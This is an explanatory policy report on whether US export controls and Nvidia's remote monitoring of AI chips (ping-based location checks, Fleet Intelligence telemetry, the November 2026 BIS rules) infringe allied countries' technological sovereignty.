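# Technological sovereignty and foreign-monitored AI chips in allied countries

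## Why does it matter to an ally who can monitor its AI chips?

AI chips are processors for training and running artificial intelligence models. Most of the advanced ones in countries allied with the United States are designed by American companies, mainly Nvidia, and remain subject to US export law after they are sold. Smugglers have taken large numbers of them to China, and to stop this, the US government and Nvidia are adding ways to check exported chips' locations remotely. For an ally that bought the chips, these checks raise a question of technological sovereignty, meaning a state's ability to use and govern the technology it depends on without another state's permission or oversight.

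### What the chips do, and who supplies them

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and so does running it for users. An AI chip can do far more of these calculations at once than an ordinary processor, and operators link thousands of them in a data centre. The chips are expensive to buy and run. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and one chip at full load uses roughly a kilowatt of power, about as much as a microwave oven left running.

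Governments have begun to treat this capacity as national infrastructure. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), tracks 185 government-backed projects. Spain is preparing a $97 million centre in Galicia for work on genomics, personalised medicine and environmental health. Abu Dhabi has a $3.5 billion cloud meant for government departments and regulated industries, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. In South Korea, a consortium led by SK Telecom spent about 73 days training a large Korean-language model for local industry, government and universities, using up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. Military use is harder to observe, but CNAS counts access to advanced capabilities for defence and intelligence among the main motives for such projects.

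A model needs chips for as long as people use it. If the chips stopped, a ministry or hospital network that relies on the model for its daily work would lose the service, much as it would lose electricity in a power cut.

Almost all of this runs on American-designed chips. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide by the end of 2025. The other large designers are Google, Amazon and AMD, all American, and China's Huawei, which made roughly 6% of the chips in 2025. CNAS finds Nvidia's processors in 45% of the infrastructure projects it tracks. The true share is probably higher, since some projects, including the Spanish one, have not disclosed which chips they will use. The index also shows that governments that built national data centres to reduce their dependence on American cloud companies mostly became dependent on chip designers instead.

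The allies' share of the world's computing power is also small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. A data centre on allied soil may also belong to an American firm. Liu and Turobov (2026) point out in *AI supply chain country report* that a government does not gain control just by hosting an activity or just by being home to the company behind it.

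Germany, Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States, while Singapore and the Gulf states, also counted as allies here, are partners on looser terms. Bargaining power is distributed differently, because American chip designers depend on foreign factories. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the specialised memory along with America's Micron, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. South Korea and the Netherlands therefore have products they could withhold. The United Arab Emirates has money. Together with Japan, it accounts for nearly two-thirds of the public investment that CNAS could find. Singapore has less to bargain with, at least in hardware, because its chip industry concentrates on older kinds of chip.

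### How American export law follows a chip

US export controls continue to apply to an item after it leaves the United States. If a Malaysian company legally buys an Nvidia server and then wants to sell it to a buyer in China, that sale is a re-export. The company needs permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Commerce Department that administers the controls, even though neither party is American.

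The same law covers many goods that were never in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US can control a chip made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. Advanced chip factories everywhere rely on such tools, so the rule can apply to advanced chips wherever they are made. The clearest case is Huawei, a Chinese company that had chips made in Taiwan by TSMC until American controls cut it off.

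US export rules for AI chips depend on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips go. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to block sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, though McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, notes a gap for Chinese firms inside the United States. Exporting a server to a Singapore data centre can thus be lawful or unlawful depending on who owns the customer. In November 2026 the administration went further and required a licence for AI chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

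An ally that buys American chips has already accepted a good deal of American authority over them, but BIS has lacked a way to check whether anyone complies.

### Smuggling, and why it led to monitoring

Many people evade the export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, roughly a third of all the AI compute in the country. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and press investigations showed had left the legal supply chain, and it separately estimated how many vendors were selling banned chips inside China and how many chips each one sold. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close.

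Both depend on guesses about smuggling that nobody has observed. Public allegations, most of them not yet proven in court, cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The model assumes that these are perhaps a quarter of the real traffic, though the true fraction could be a tenth or four-fifths. Customs records give some independent support. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The existence of the trade, at least, is no longer in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that on December 3, 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed computers with Nvidia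 chips were being smuggled into China.

Chip smuggling became a problem for friendly countries because the chips usually pass through a third country on their way to China. According to the researcher Erich Grunewald in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Until the chips move, the smuggler looks like any other customer. The case of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether chips have been smuggled. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inspections of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

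BIS has few people to inspect data centres in person, which led to the idea of using the chips themselves to verify their location. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for exported advanced chips, and the White House endorsed exploring the idea that July. Nobody knows in advance which buyer is a front, so the checks have to cover honest buyers too, and most honest buyers abroad are in allied and partner countries.

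### Sovereignty is not self-sufficiency

By the three definitions below, a country can buy every chip it uses from abroad and still have technological sovereignty, provided it could buy them from someone else. Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, defined technology sovereignty in 2020 as a state's ability to provide the technologies it considers critical, by developing them or by sourcing them elsewhere "without one-sided structural dependency". Germany's Council for Technological Sovereignty (2025) likewise accepts imports from friendly countries and objects only to one-sided dependency on any single one. *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty* (Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad, 2026) describes it as the ability to make meaningful choices about technology without getting locked in. If an ally objects that American monitoring infringes its technological sovereignty, an American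 official would therefore be wrong to reply that it never had any simply because it imports its chips.

However, these definitions are mostly about supply, and a monitored chip meets that standard well enough because it arrives and works. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) is more relevant here because it treats sovereignty as operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them within local limits and policies. An ally whose chips are monitored from abroad keeps that ability, but someone else can also observe the system, on terms the ally may not have helped write.

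Data sovereignty is a narrower concept. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), following Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses the term for jurisdiction over personal and government data. Europe's wider debate grew partly out of this issue. The Council for Technological Sovereignty points to the Patriot Act of 2001 and the CLOUD Act of 2018, American laws that oblige US companies to disclose user data even when it is stored outside the United States. But a government can secure jurisdiction over its data without settling who can monitor its chips. If a Spanish hospital keeps its patient records in Galicia, on machines that a Spanish public body owns and runs, the records are under Spanish law. The processors in those machines could still report their location to a company in California without any patient data leaving the building.

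No country has complete sovereignty in this field. Even the United States cannot make its best chips without Taiwanese and Dutch help. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests the term "partial sovereignty" for what countries really pursue, which is control over some layers of the technology and dependence in others. France funds its own AI developers and wants a European preference in public purchasing, but it still uses Nvidia's chips. Singapore stresses connection to global networks in its strategy and concentrates on keeping control of governance, data and applications. The same location check would probably cause more concern in France than in Singapore.

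### Location, activity and control

How much sovereignty an ally gives up depends on what the outsider can do. When people talk about "tracking" chips, they tend to conflate three quite different powers.

An outsider may know where a chip is. Location verification is any method of confirming a chip's location, and the leading proposal is to time how long the chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place.

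An outsider may also know what a chip is doing. Some of this information comes from telemetry, the operating data a chip reports about itself, such as temperature, power draw and how busy it is. Workload verification goes further and is meant to identify what kind of computation the chip is running. Monitoring a chip's location or activity is passive, because collecting the information does not change how the chip behaves.

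An outsider may also be able to control the chip remotely by slowing it, locking it or, in the extreme case, switching it off with a "kill switch".

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on failures of civilian control over AI systems, lists much the same three tasks (verifying location, verifying workloads, and enforcing restrictions on use) among the open technical problems of governing AI hardware. These tasks don't have to be implemented together. Transformer notes that checking a chip's location by timing its replies requires no kill switch and exposes none of the data the chip processes.

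The South Korean training run illustrates how location data, telemetry and remote control differ. Nothing suggests that anyone outside the project monitored it. But someone with location data alone would have learned that about 1,500 advanced chips were in South Korea, which the buyer had presumably already told Nvidia. Someone with telemetry could have seen the chips running at full capacity for ten weeks and guessed that they were training a large model. Someone with remote control could have stopped the run partway through.

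### What allies fear, and what they might gain

One worry is that a foreign government, a commercial rival or a hacker might misuse the records that officials or companies collect to catch smugglers. Those records could also show where an ally keeps its computing power and how heavily that power is used.

A second worry is that a modest requirement could grow. Once chips routinely report their location, a later Congress or administration could require reports on their workloads, and then a way to shut them off.

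The third reason is dependence on one supplier. An ally that cannot buy comparable chips elsewhere has to accept whatever monitoring comes with that supplier's chips. Some critics of the Chip Security Act fear that it would help Huawei, because allies that have an alternative may switch to it.

Supporters of monitoring argue that it would let American companies sell more chips abroad. If officials in Washington can confirm that the last shipment to Malaysia or the Emirates is still there, they have less reason to refuse the next one.

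## What can a monitored chip reveal, and to whom?

To confirm that a shipment of chips is still in Malaysia, officials in Washington need a measurement that the chips' owner cannot easily fake. GPS can locate a device to within a few metres, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that the signal may not reach the inside of a data centre and that someone with about $200 of equipment can imitate it. The paper favours timing how long a message takes to travel between the chip and a server. This method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, because no message travels faster than light.

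### Timing a chip's reply

The method is usually called ping-based location verification, after the "ping" that network engineers send to see whether a machine is online. It needs a landmark server, which is a server at a known place that sends the timed signals. One check goes roughly like this:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have guessed beforehand, and starts a clock.
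2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already contain a suitable key. According to Nvidia, the key goes into the silicon at the factory, and neither software nor the host computer can read it.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid one shows that this particular chip produced the reply, and the random number shows that it did so after the challenge went out.
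4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The conversion takes one line:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Here *d* is the distance between the server and the chip, *t* is the time on the clock, and *v* is the speed of the signal. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. The formula divides by two because the message travels out and back, so each millisecond on the clock allows for 100 km of distance.

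Suppose a company says that its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and one of them responds to a landmark server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the 2 milliseconds include the trip there and back, so the chip is at most 200 km from the server. It can't be in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable.

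A slow reply is much less informative. If the same chip took 30 milliseconds, it could be anywhere within 3,000 km, including Hong Kong and Guangzhou, or it could be in Johor with a bad connection. Cables bend, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip takes time to compute its signature. These delays all add to the measured time, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius. The operator can repeat the measurement and keep the fastest reply, since ordinary delays can only make a chip look further away than it is. But some honest owners' connections will still be too slow to confirm where their chips are, so a failed check is only a reason to investigate further.

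Using several landmark servers together can narrow the area. If a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from Singapore, also pings the chip and gets an answer in 3.2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 320 km of Kuala Lumpur as well as within 200 km of Singapore. The two circles overlap in an area that excludes roughly the south-eastern half of the Singapore circle. Southern Malaysia, Singapore itself and a stretch of the Sumatran coast are still possible. Network researchers have located computers this way since at least 2004. A full set of measurements takes time, though, and if hundreds of servers ping one target at once, the traffic can resemble an attack meant to overwhelm it.

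The servers also have to be reasonably close to the chips. An American system for checking chips in Johor would need a server in Malaysia or Singapore, so it would depend partly on the cooperation of the countries it covers.

How much the checks reveal depends on their purpose. IAPS distinguishes showing that a chip is not in a restricted country from finding a chip anywhere in the world without knowing beforehand where it might be. For the Johor chip, the single server in Singapore was enough to rule out China, and the server's operator learned very little else. IAPS thinks this narrower check is probably worth adding as soon as possible, while finding chips anywhere still has unsolved problems. It also says the scheme lets owners back up claims about their own chips without giving anyone the power to monitor them unilaterally. An ally worried about its sovereignty has good reason to insist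 on the narrower check, which is also enough for most of the smuggling problem.

### Accuracy, cost and blind spots

CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* compares the available methods on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. GPS, for example, does well on accuracy but badly on security. CSET judged ping-based verification and physical inspection the most feasible. It found pings more robust than inventory software, video inspections, inspections by mail and other ways of locating a chip remotely. Pings are also cheaper and easier to scale than sending people to data centres.

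CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At 100 km per millisecond, that leaves room for only a third of a millisecond of stray delay. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, uses a figure of about 50 miles, and IAPS gives a range from 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. Most of that range is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but even 20 miles is too coarse to separate neighbouring data centres reliably, or to tell Singapore from the Malaysian side of the strait.

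CSET judged the cost "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic, and thought a scheme needing only new software would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, about the price of thirty H100s. Even a figure many times higher would be small next to the value of the chips. Time may not be a great obstacle either. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out a range of checks that policymakers could put in place in about a year.

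The more serious weakness is that a chip's location does not show who is using it. If a Chinese company rents chips in Johor over the internet, the chips will pass every location check, because they are in Johor. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server. The ping would look the same whether the chip was running regional cloud services for an American company or was part of a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China.

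Some owners will also try to fake a permitted location. According to Voltgrid News, adversaries with enough resources could succeed, and IAPS accepts that moderately capable ones might too. A system is easier to fool if it narrows its location estimate by relying on how internet traffic usually behaves, rather than on the speed of light alone. IAPS still expects timing checks to deter most smugglers, especially when combined with a central register of chips, because faking the location of thousands of chips at once would be expensive.

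CSET judges that location verification would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but that its shortcomings "have received insufficient attention to date". This seems about right. When a ping comes back too slowly, or not at all, BIS can send some of its few inspectors to find out what happened.

CSET therefore recommends combining pings with physical inspections in a centralised system. A single organisation would know where each chip is supposed to be and check that it is there, even after the chip had changed hands several times. Otherwise each new owner would take on the duty to report, and a dishonest one could neglect it. CSET would let companies try their own methods before BIS decides what to require, and would have a trusted third party run the servers.

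Centralisation makes cheating harder because it puts the intended location of every chip into one record. The drawback for an ally is that this record would reveal far more than any single ping.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

CSET's system is still a proposal, but Nvidia already runs a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The service covers more than 100,000 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells). Nvidia has not published how many of these chips are in use, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of them the service covers.

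The service mostly does maintenance. Someone who runs ten thousand chips wants to know which are overheating, running out-of-date software or about to fail. To find out, the customer installs a small program, called the agent, on each machine. By default, the agent sends operating data every minute, updates an inventory every hour and checks the chips' integrity once a day, according to the *Configuration* page of Nvidia's technical documentation for the agent.

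The inventory matters most for export control. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists the inventory's fields. Each machine's entry gives its city, country and coordinates, along with the type, number and serial numbers of its GPUs. It also includes the machine's name, network addresses, software versions, and the dates it joined and left the service.

The telemetry covers power, temperature, load, clock speed and memory use, and the agent can also monitor the data links between chips. None of this is needed to find a smuggled chip.

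In the integrity check, which engineers call attestation, the chip uses a built-in key to sign measurements of its own state, and Nvidia's servers compare them with the expected values. A pass means that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, the low-level software that runs it. Nvidia offers this check only for Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Older chips, including the A100, can still use the rest of the service. Nvidia's release notes, *Fleet Intelligence*, describe the update that added the A100. So for the large stock of older chips in allied countries, the inventory relies on what the machine reports about itself.

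It is less clear how the service locates a machine. The Decoder, relaying a Reuters report, describes a method much like a ping, in which the software infers the country from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia does not explain the method in its description of the inventory. The coordinates can look more precise than they are. The sample report in the documentation lists a machine in Baltimore and gives its latitude and longitude to four decimal places, a precision of about ten metres, but the point is some 27 km south of the city centre. These are only sample data, but an official reading a real report could assume the location is as accurate as the decimals suggest.

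### Where the data go, and what the customer can switch off

The agent sends its data over the internet to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer logs in to a dashboard to see it. Nvidia therefore receives all of the data first. Nvidia's *Settings* page gives a default storage period of 365 days, which the customer can change. Nvidia also makes some use of the data itself, gathering what it describes as anonymous signals about faults across all its customers to predict failures.

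A customer can invite its cloud provider, or anyone else, to view its records, and cloud providers see slightly more hardware detail, according to Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing*. BIS becomes involved through audits. The customer can download an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia, and Nvidia's *CLI guide* shows how to confirm that the signature matches the file, so an auditor can be confident that nobody has edited the report since Nvidia signed it.

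The report can still be incomplete, because it omits any machine that never joined the service. Machines that have left can appear, with the date they left. If a company bought 1,000 servers and enrolled 800, its signed report would be authentic but would show only 800. To detect the missing 200, the auditor has to compare the report with a record of what Nvidia's distributors sold.

The government of the country where the chips are does not automatically get a copy under this arrangement. The Malaysian authorities, for example, would have to ask the neocloud for access, although the neocloud could easily grant it with the sharing feature.

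On paper, the customer has a good deal of control. It can switch off all the operating data or only some components, such as power or utilisation. It can make the agent report every 24 hours instead of every minute, switch off the inventory and the integrity check, and withdraw a machine from the service with a single command. A neocloud could therefore keep sending the inventory, with its locations and serial numbers, without the operating data. But Nvidia designed these options when the service was voluntary, and it did not specify in its November announcement which of them a neocloud may still use.

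Nvidia has published the agent's source code and describes the agent as read-only, meaning that it collects information but changes nothing on the machine. A customer's engineers can check this by reading the code, or they can have the agent write its output to a file and see exactly what data it would send. They cannot inspect Nvidia's servers this way, so they have to rely on contracts and the law to govern what happens to the data after it arrives.

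When Nvidia first presented the software in 2025, it also said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Reading the agent's code cannot confirm or refute this, because the claim is about the chips.

### What an outsider could work out

The risk comes from knowing the approximate location of every chip, since it would be hard to do harm with a single ping. A rival who learned that a certain chip was within 200 km of Singapore would know less than it could read in a property developer's press release about a data center.

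Anyone who obtained the full inventory for an allied country could add up the chips by type and city to work out the country's computing capacity, including any that the government had chosen not to announce. The enrolment dates would show how fast that capacity was growing. Several thousand new chips appearing in a provincial town over one month would reveal the opening of a new data centre. A central register with regular pings would also reveal much of this, in less detail.

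IAPS treats this kind of inference as a possible benefit. It suggests that regulators could look for large clusters of chips in one region, as a sign that someone was training AI models there, and could make a ballpark estimate of how big a model it was. The arithmetic is simple. The total amount of computation in a training run is roughly

number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × duration

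The South Korean training run used up to 1,536 chips for about 73 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, about right for an H100, and the run achieved 40% of that, the total was about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The speed and the 40% are assumptions, so the total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. A competitor with these figures would still know roughly what class of model the Koreans were building, possibly months before its release.

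The inventory gives the number and type of chips. An outsider needs telemetry to tell how long a training run lasted, and power data are probably the most useful kind. In a large run, thousands of chips work on the same problem together, so they tend to draw close to their maximum power for weeks. If one part fails, the others usually have to stop and wait. Chips that answer users' questions are busier when people are awake. Fleet Intelligence reports each chip's power draw as a percentage of the maximum, so the two patterns should be fairly easy to tell apart on a graph. With a reading every minute, an observer might see when the run started, was interrupted, and ended. Daily readings would hide the interruptions but still show roughly when a 73-day run began and ended.

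Guesses about what the chips are running can be wrong. A long scientific simulation keeps many chips busy for weeks, as training does, and an operator can run training and user requests on the same machines. Data on the traffic between chips would help an observer, because training normally requires constant exchange, but the observer could still be wrong.

Some of the more sensitive details in the record look harmless. The customer names its machines and can label them, and a careless administrator may well name a group of servers after the ministry that rents them. The service also checks each machine against Nvidia's list of known security flaws. A hacker with the results and the network addresses in the inventory would know which machines to attack and how. For an ally, this may be a more practical danger than a rival estimating the size of its next language model.

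### What neither method shows

Neither a ping nor Fleet Intelligence reveals what the chips are processing. The reply to a ping contains the signed random number and whatever identifies the chip. Nvidia says the Fleet Intelligence agent collects only data about the machine and its state. For instance, it reports how much memory is in use but not what the memory contains. It also does not send out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or users' prompts.

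For the same reason, an observer cannot tell what a model is for. If a hospital and an intelligence agency each ran a model on 500 chips at the same load, their telemetry could look identical. The observer would need another source to learn who rented which machines. A neocloud's records may not make that obvious, since its inventory describes hardware, not customers.

### Chips with no outside connection

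A landmark server cannot ping a chip that has no connection to the outside world. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies deliberately isolate some of their computers, because a machine that cannot be reached over the internet is much harder to hack. A smuggled chip that someone has disconnected would also fail to respond. IAPS treats chips that do not report their location, or have stopped doing so, as suspicious, so an isolated military cluster would be flagged for investigation from its first day unless it had an exemption.

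Fleet Intelligence has an offline mode for machines without network access. In this mode, according to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the agent writes its readings to files on the machine. A ministry could inspect these files and decide what to hand over. The files would be weak proof of location, because the ministry would have had them before anyone else and no outside server would have timed a reply.

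Someone therefore has to inspect the chips in person, which is slow. An inspector can read the serial numbers and compare them with the sales records, and Nvidia has said it will continue such checks at customers' sites.

A physical inspection is also more intrusive than a ping. An inspector learns which building the chips are in, how many there are, what other equipment is nearby and how good the security is. An ally that disconnects its military chips to avoid foreign monitoring could therefore have to admit a foreign inspector, unless Washington accepted the findings of the ally's own inspectors.

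The table sets out who receives each kind of information first, and what a rival or partner could learn by getting hold of it.

| Type of data | Who receives it first | What an ally's rival or partner could learn |
|---|---|---|
| One timed reply from one chip | The operator of the landmark server | That the chip is within a certain distance of the server, and perhaps that it is not in China |
| Timed replies from every chip, with a central register | The organisation that runs the system | Roughly how much computing power the country has, in which regions, and how fast it is growing |
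| Fleet Intelligence inventory | Nvidia | The type, number, serial numbers and approximate location of the chips, and which machines run outdated software |
| Fleet Intelligence telemetry | Nvidia | How heavily the chips are in use, and probably when a large training run started and ended |
| Fleet Intelligence integrity check | Nvidia | Whether a chip is genuine and its firmware intact (Blackwell and Vera Rubin only) |
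| On-site inspection | The inspector | The exact building, the number of chips, the surrounding equipment and the site's security |
| Users' data, model weights and prompts | Nobody, by these methods | Nothing |

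## What does the United States require of chips in allied countries?

As of early December 2026, no general US law requires an AI chip in an allied country to report its location. US law regulates who may buy advanced chips and, since November, who may rent them. Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, but that is company policy. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress may soon pass as part of its annual defence bill, would create a legal duty to verify where chips are.

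### The AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 to November 2026

In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, could buy chips with few limits. China and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. Most of the world was in between, including Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Poland and Switzerland. Each of these countries could generally buy up to about 50,000 H100s over three years, though companies could get more by accepting security conditions. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg,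 describes the rule's terms as access to the best American chips and models for those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations".

Allies in the middle tier objected. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, and the European Commission protested publicly. A cloud company with data centres in Germany and Poland would have faced different limits in each country, even though the border between them hardly matters for most other goods.

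The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one. The announcement came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

For the next eighteen months the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations but was not applied. It had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies to a different part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether that requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) answered on May 31, 2026 that it did, which meant that a German distributor selling servers to the Munich office of a Chinese company, for example, had needed a licence throughout.

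BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including its control on the weights of advanced AI models. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The United States no longer assigns allies a tier or a national limit, but the chips they buy are still under American jurisdiction.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The rule that rescinded the tiers also created a new control. BIS released the rule on November 15, 2026, and it took effect on November 19. It is an "interim final rule", which is binding while BIS collects public comments. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, so allied governments and companies can still try to change the rule.

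The main purpose of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they are not allowed to buy. Location checks cannot detect such rentals. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said it wanted to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

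Under the new rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The rule treats companies from Hong Kong, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo in the same way. It applies worldwide, so Germany and Japan have no exemption.

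BIS has used this unit since *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), its October 2023 revision of the chip rules. For a single chip, the formula is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

A chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, because the numbers are half as long. Multiplying operations per second by the number of bits therefore gives the same score in both cases. Nvidia's H200, for example, can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives a threshold of roughly 760 chips. The newer Blackwell B200 can do about 4,500 trillion, so its TPP is about 36,000 and the threshold falls to about 330 chips.

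The threshold, equivalent to 760 H200 chips, is a small share of a large data centre's computing power. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so that much computing power would have cost about $26 million at the H100's release price. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has more than 4,000 Blackwell chips and would reach the threshold by renting about a twelfth of them to Chinese companies. Because the threshold is fixed in TPP, it will allow fewer chips with each faster generation unless BIS raises it.

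### What an operator has to find out

Suppose a neocloud in Frankfurt rents 800 H200s to the European branch of a Chinese carmaker. The chips' combined TPP is about 12.7 million, which is over the threshold. If the neocloud orders more chips for the same data centre, the seller needs a BIS licence to deliver them. As the rule is worded, this seems to apply even if the new chips are for a German hospital.

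The requirement applies only if the seller knows about the carmaker. But US export law counts awareness of a high probability as "knowledge", so a seller takes a risk by not asking. In practice, Nvidia or its distributor will ask the neocloud, which will have to ask each customer where it and its ultimate parent company are headquartered. The carmaker's branch may be a German company with German staff, but its parent is in China. If a reseller rents the chips, the neocloud also needs to know who the reseller's customers are, because the rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company.

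The neocloud then has to add up how much computing power all such customers can use. Splitting the chips between sites may not lower the total. If the neocloud rents the carmaker 400 chips in Frankfurt and 400 in Munich, BIS can count them together as "linked data centers" when the two sites share work as one system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether this applies to them, and to consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

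After the chips arrive, the operator has to keep checking whether a licence is required. A later transfer, or a change from a permitted use to one above the threshold, can also require one, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". An American agency would find it hard to make a company in Frankfurt end a contract that is legal in Germany, but it can make sure that the company gets no more American chips. BIS also made claims about whether earlier such arrangements were legal, so some operators may face questions about those too. Morrison Foerster call the claims contestable.

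The November rule relies on paperwork, and none of these requirements involves a signal from the chip. An allied operator that applies for a licence will have to tell a foreign government about its customers, and it may well find that information more sensitive than the chips' location.

### New licences for five countries

The same rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. It also covers transfers within each country, so a company in Singapore needs a licence to sell its chips to another company there. BIS cited the risk of diversion to China.

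BIS restored older licence requirements at the same time for several groups of countries, one of which includes the United Arab Emirates. Germany and Japan are in none of these groups, so a German or Japanese company can still buy Nvidia's chips for ordinary use without a licence.

In the five newly listed countries, the licence requirement does not apply to buyers and users with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. If Microsoft wants 5,000 Blackwell chips for a data centre in Singapore, the exporter has to report the transaction but does not need a licence. If a Singaporean cloud company wants the same chips for a data centre there, the exporter must first get a licence from BIS.

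BIS presumably trusts American companies more because it can punish them more easily. But the exclusion gives Singapore a reason to let American companies own its data centres, and many governments have been funding national computing projects to avoid that.

### Nvidia's own requirement

NVIDIA's requirement to run Fleet Intelligence, announced on November 30, 2026, applies to "non-US Neocloud providers" and makes no exception for allies. Nebius, a neocloud headquartered in Amsterdam, therefore seems to be covered just as a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur is. "Non-US" most naturally refers to the company's nationality rather than where its chips are. If so, CoreWeave, an American neocloud, would be exempt even for the chips in its European data centres.

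Many owners of AI chips are not neoclouds. The announcement does not mention ministries, universities or hospitals that run their own machines, and it presumably does not cover the large American cloud companies either. "Neocloud" is an industry nickname with no agreed legal definition, so a telecoms company that rents out some of its GPUs may not know whether it is one.

Fleet Intelligence already includes about 100,000 GPUs, but Megaspeed alone imported 136,000 processors. The service would therefore have to grow much larger before it could account for the chips that most worry US officials.

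The announcement left open when the requirement starts, whether it covers chips already installed, and what happens to a customer that refuses. The obvious penalty would be to stop supplying the customer, and a neocloud without Nvidia's newest chips would soon struggle to compete. Nvidia described the tool as a way for customers to verify their products "for BIS audits", but did not specify how often BIS would ask for a report or how much of the data BIS would see.

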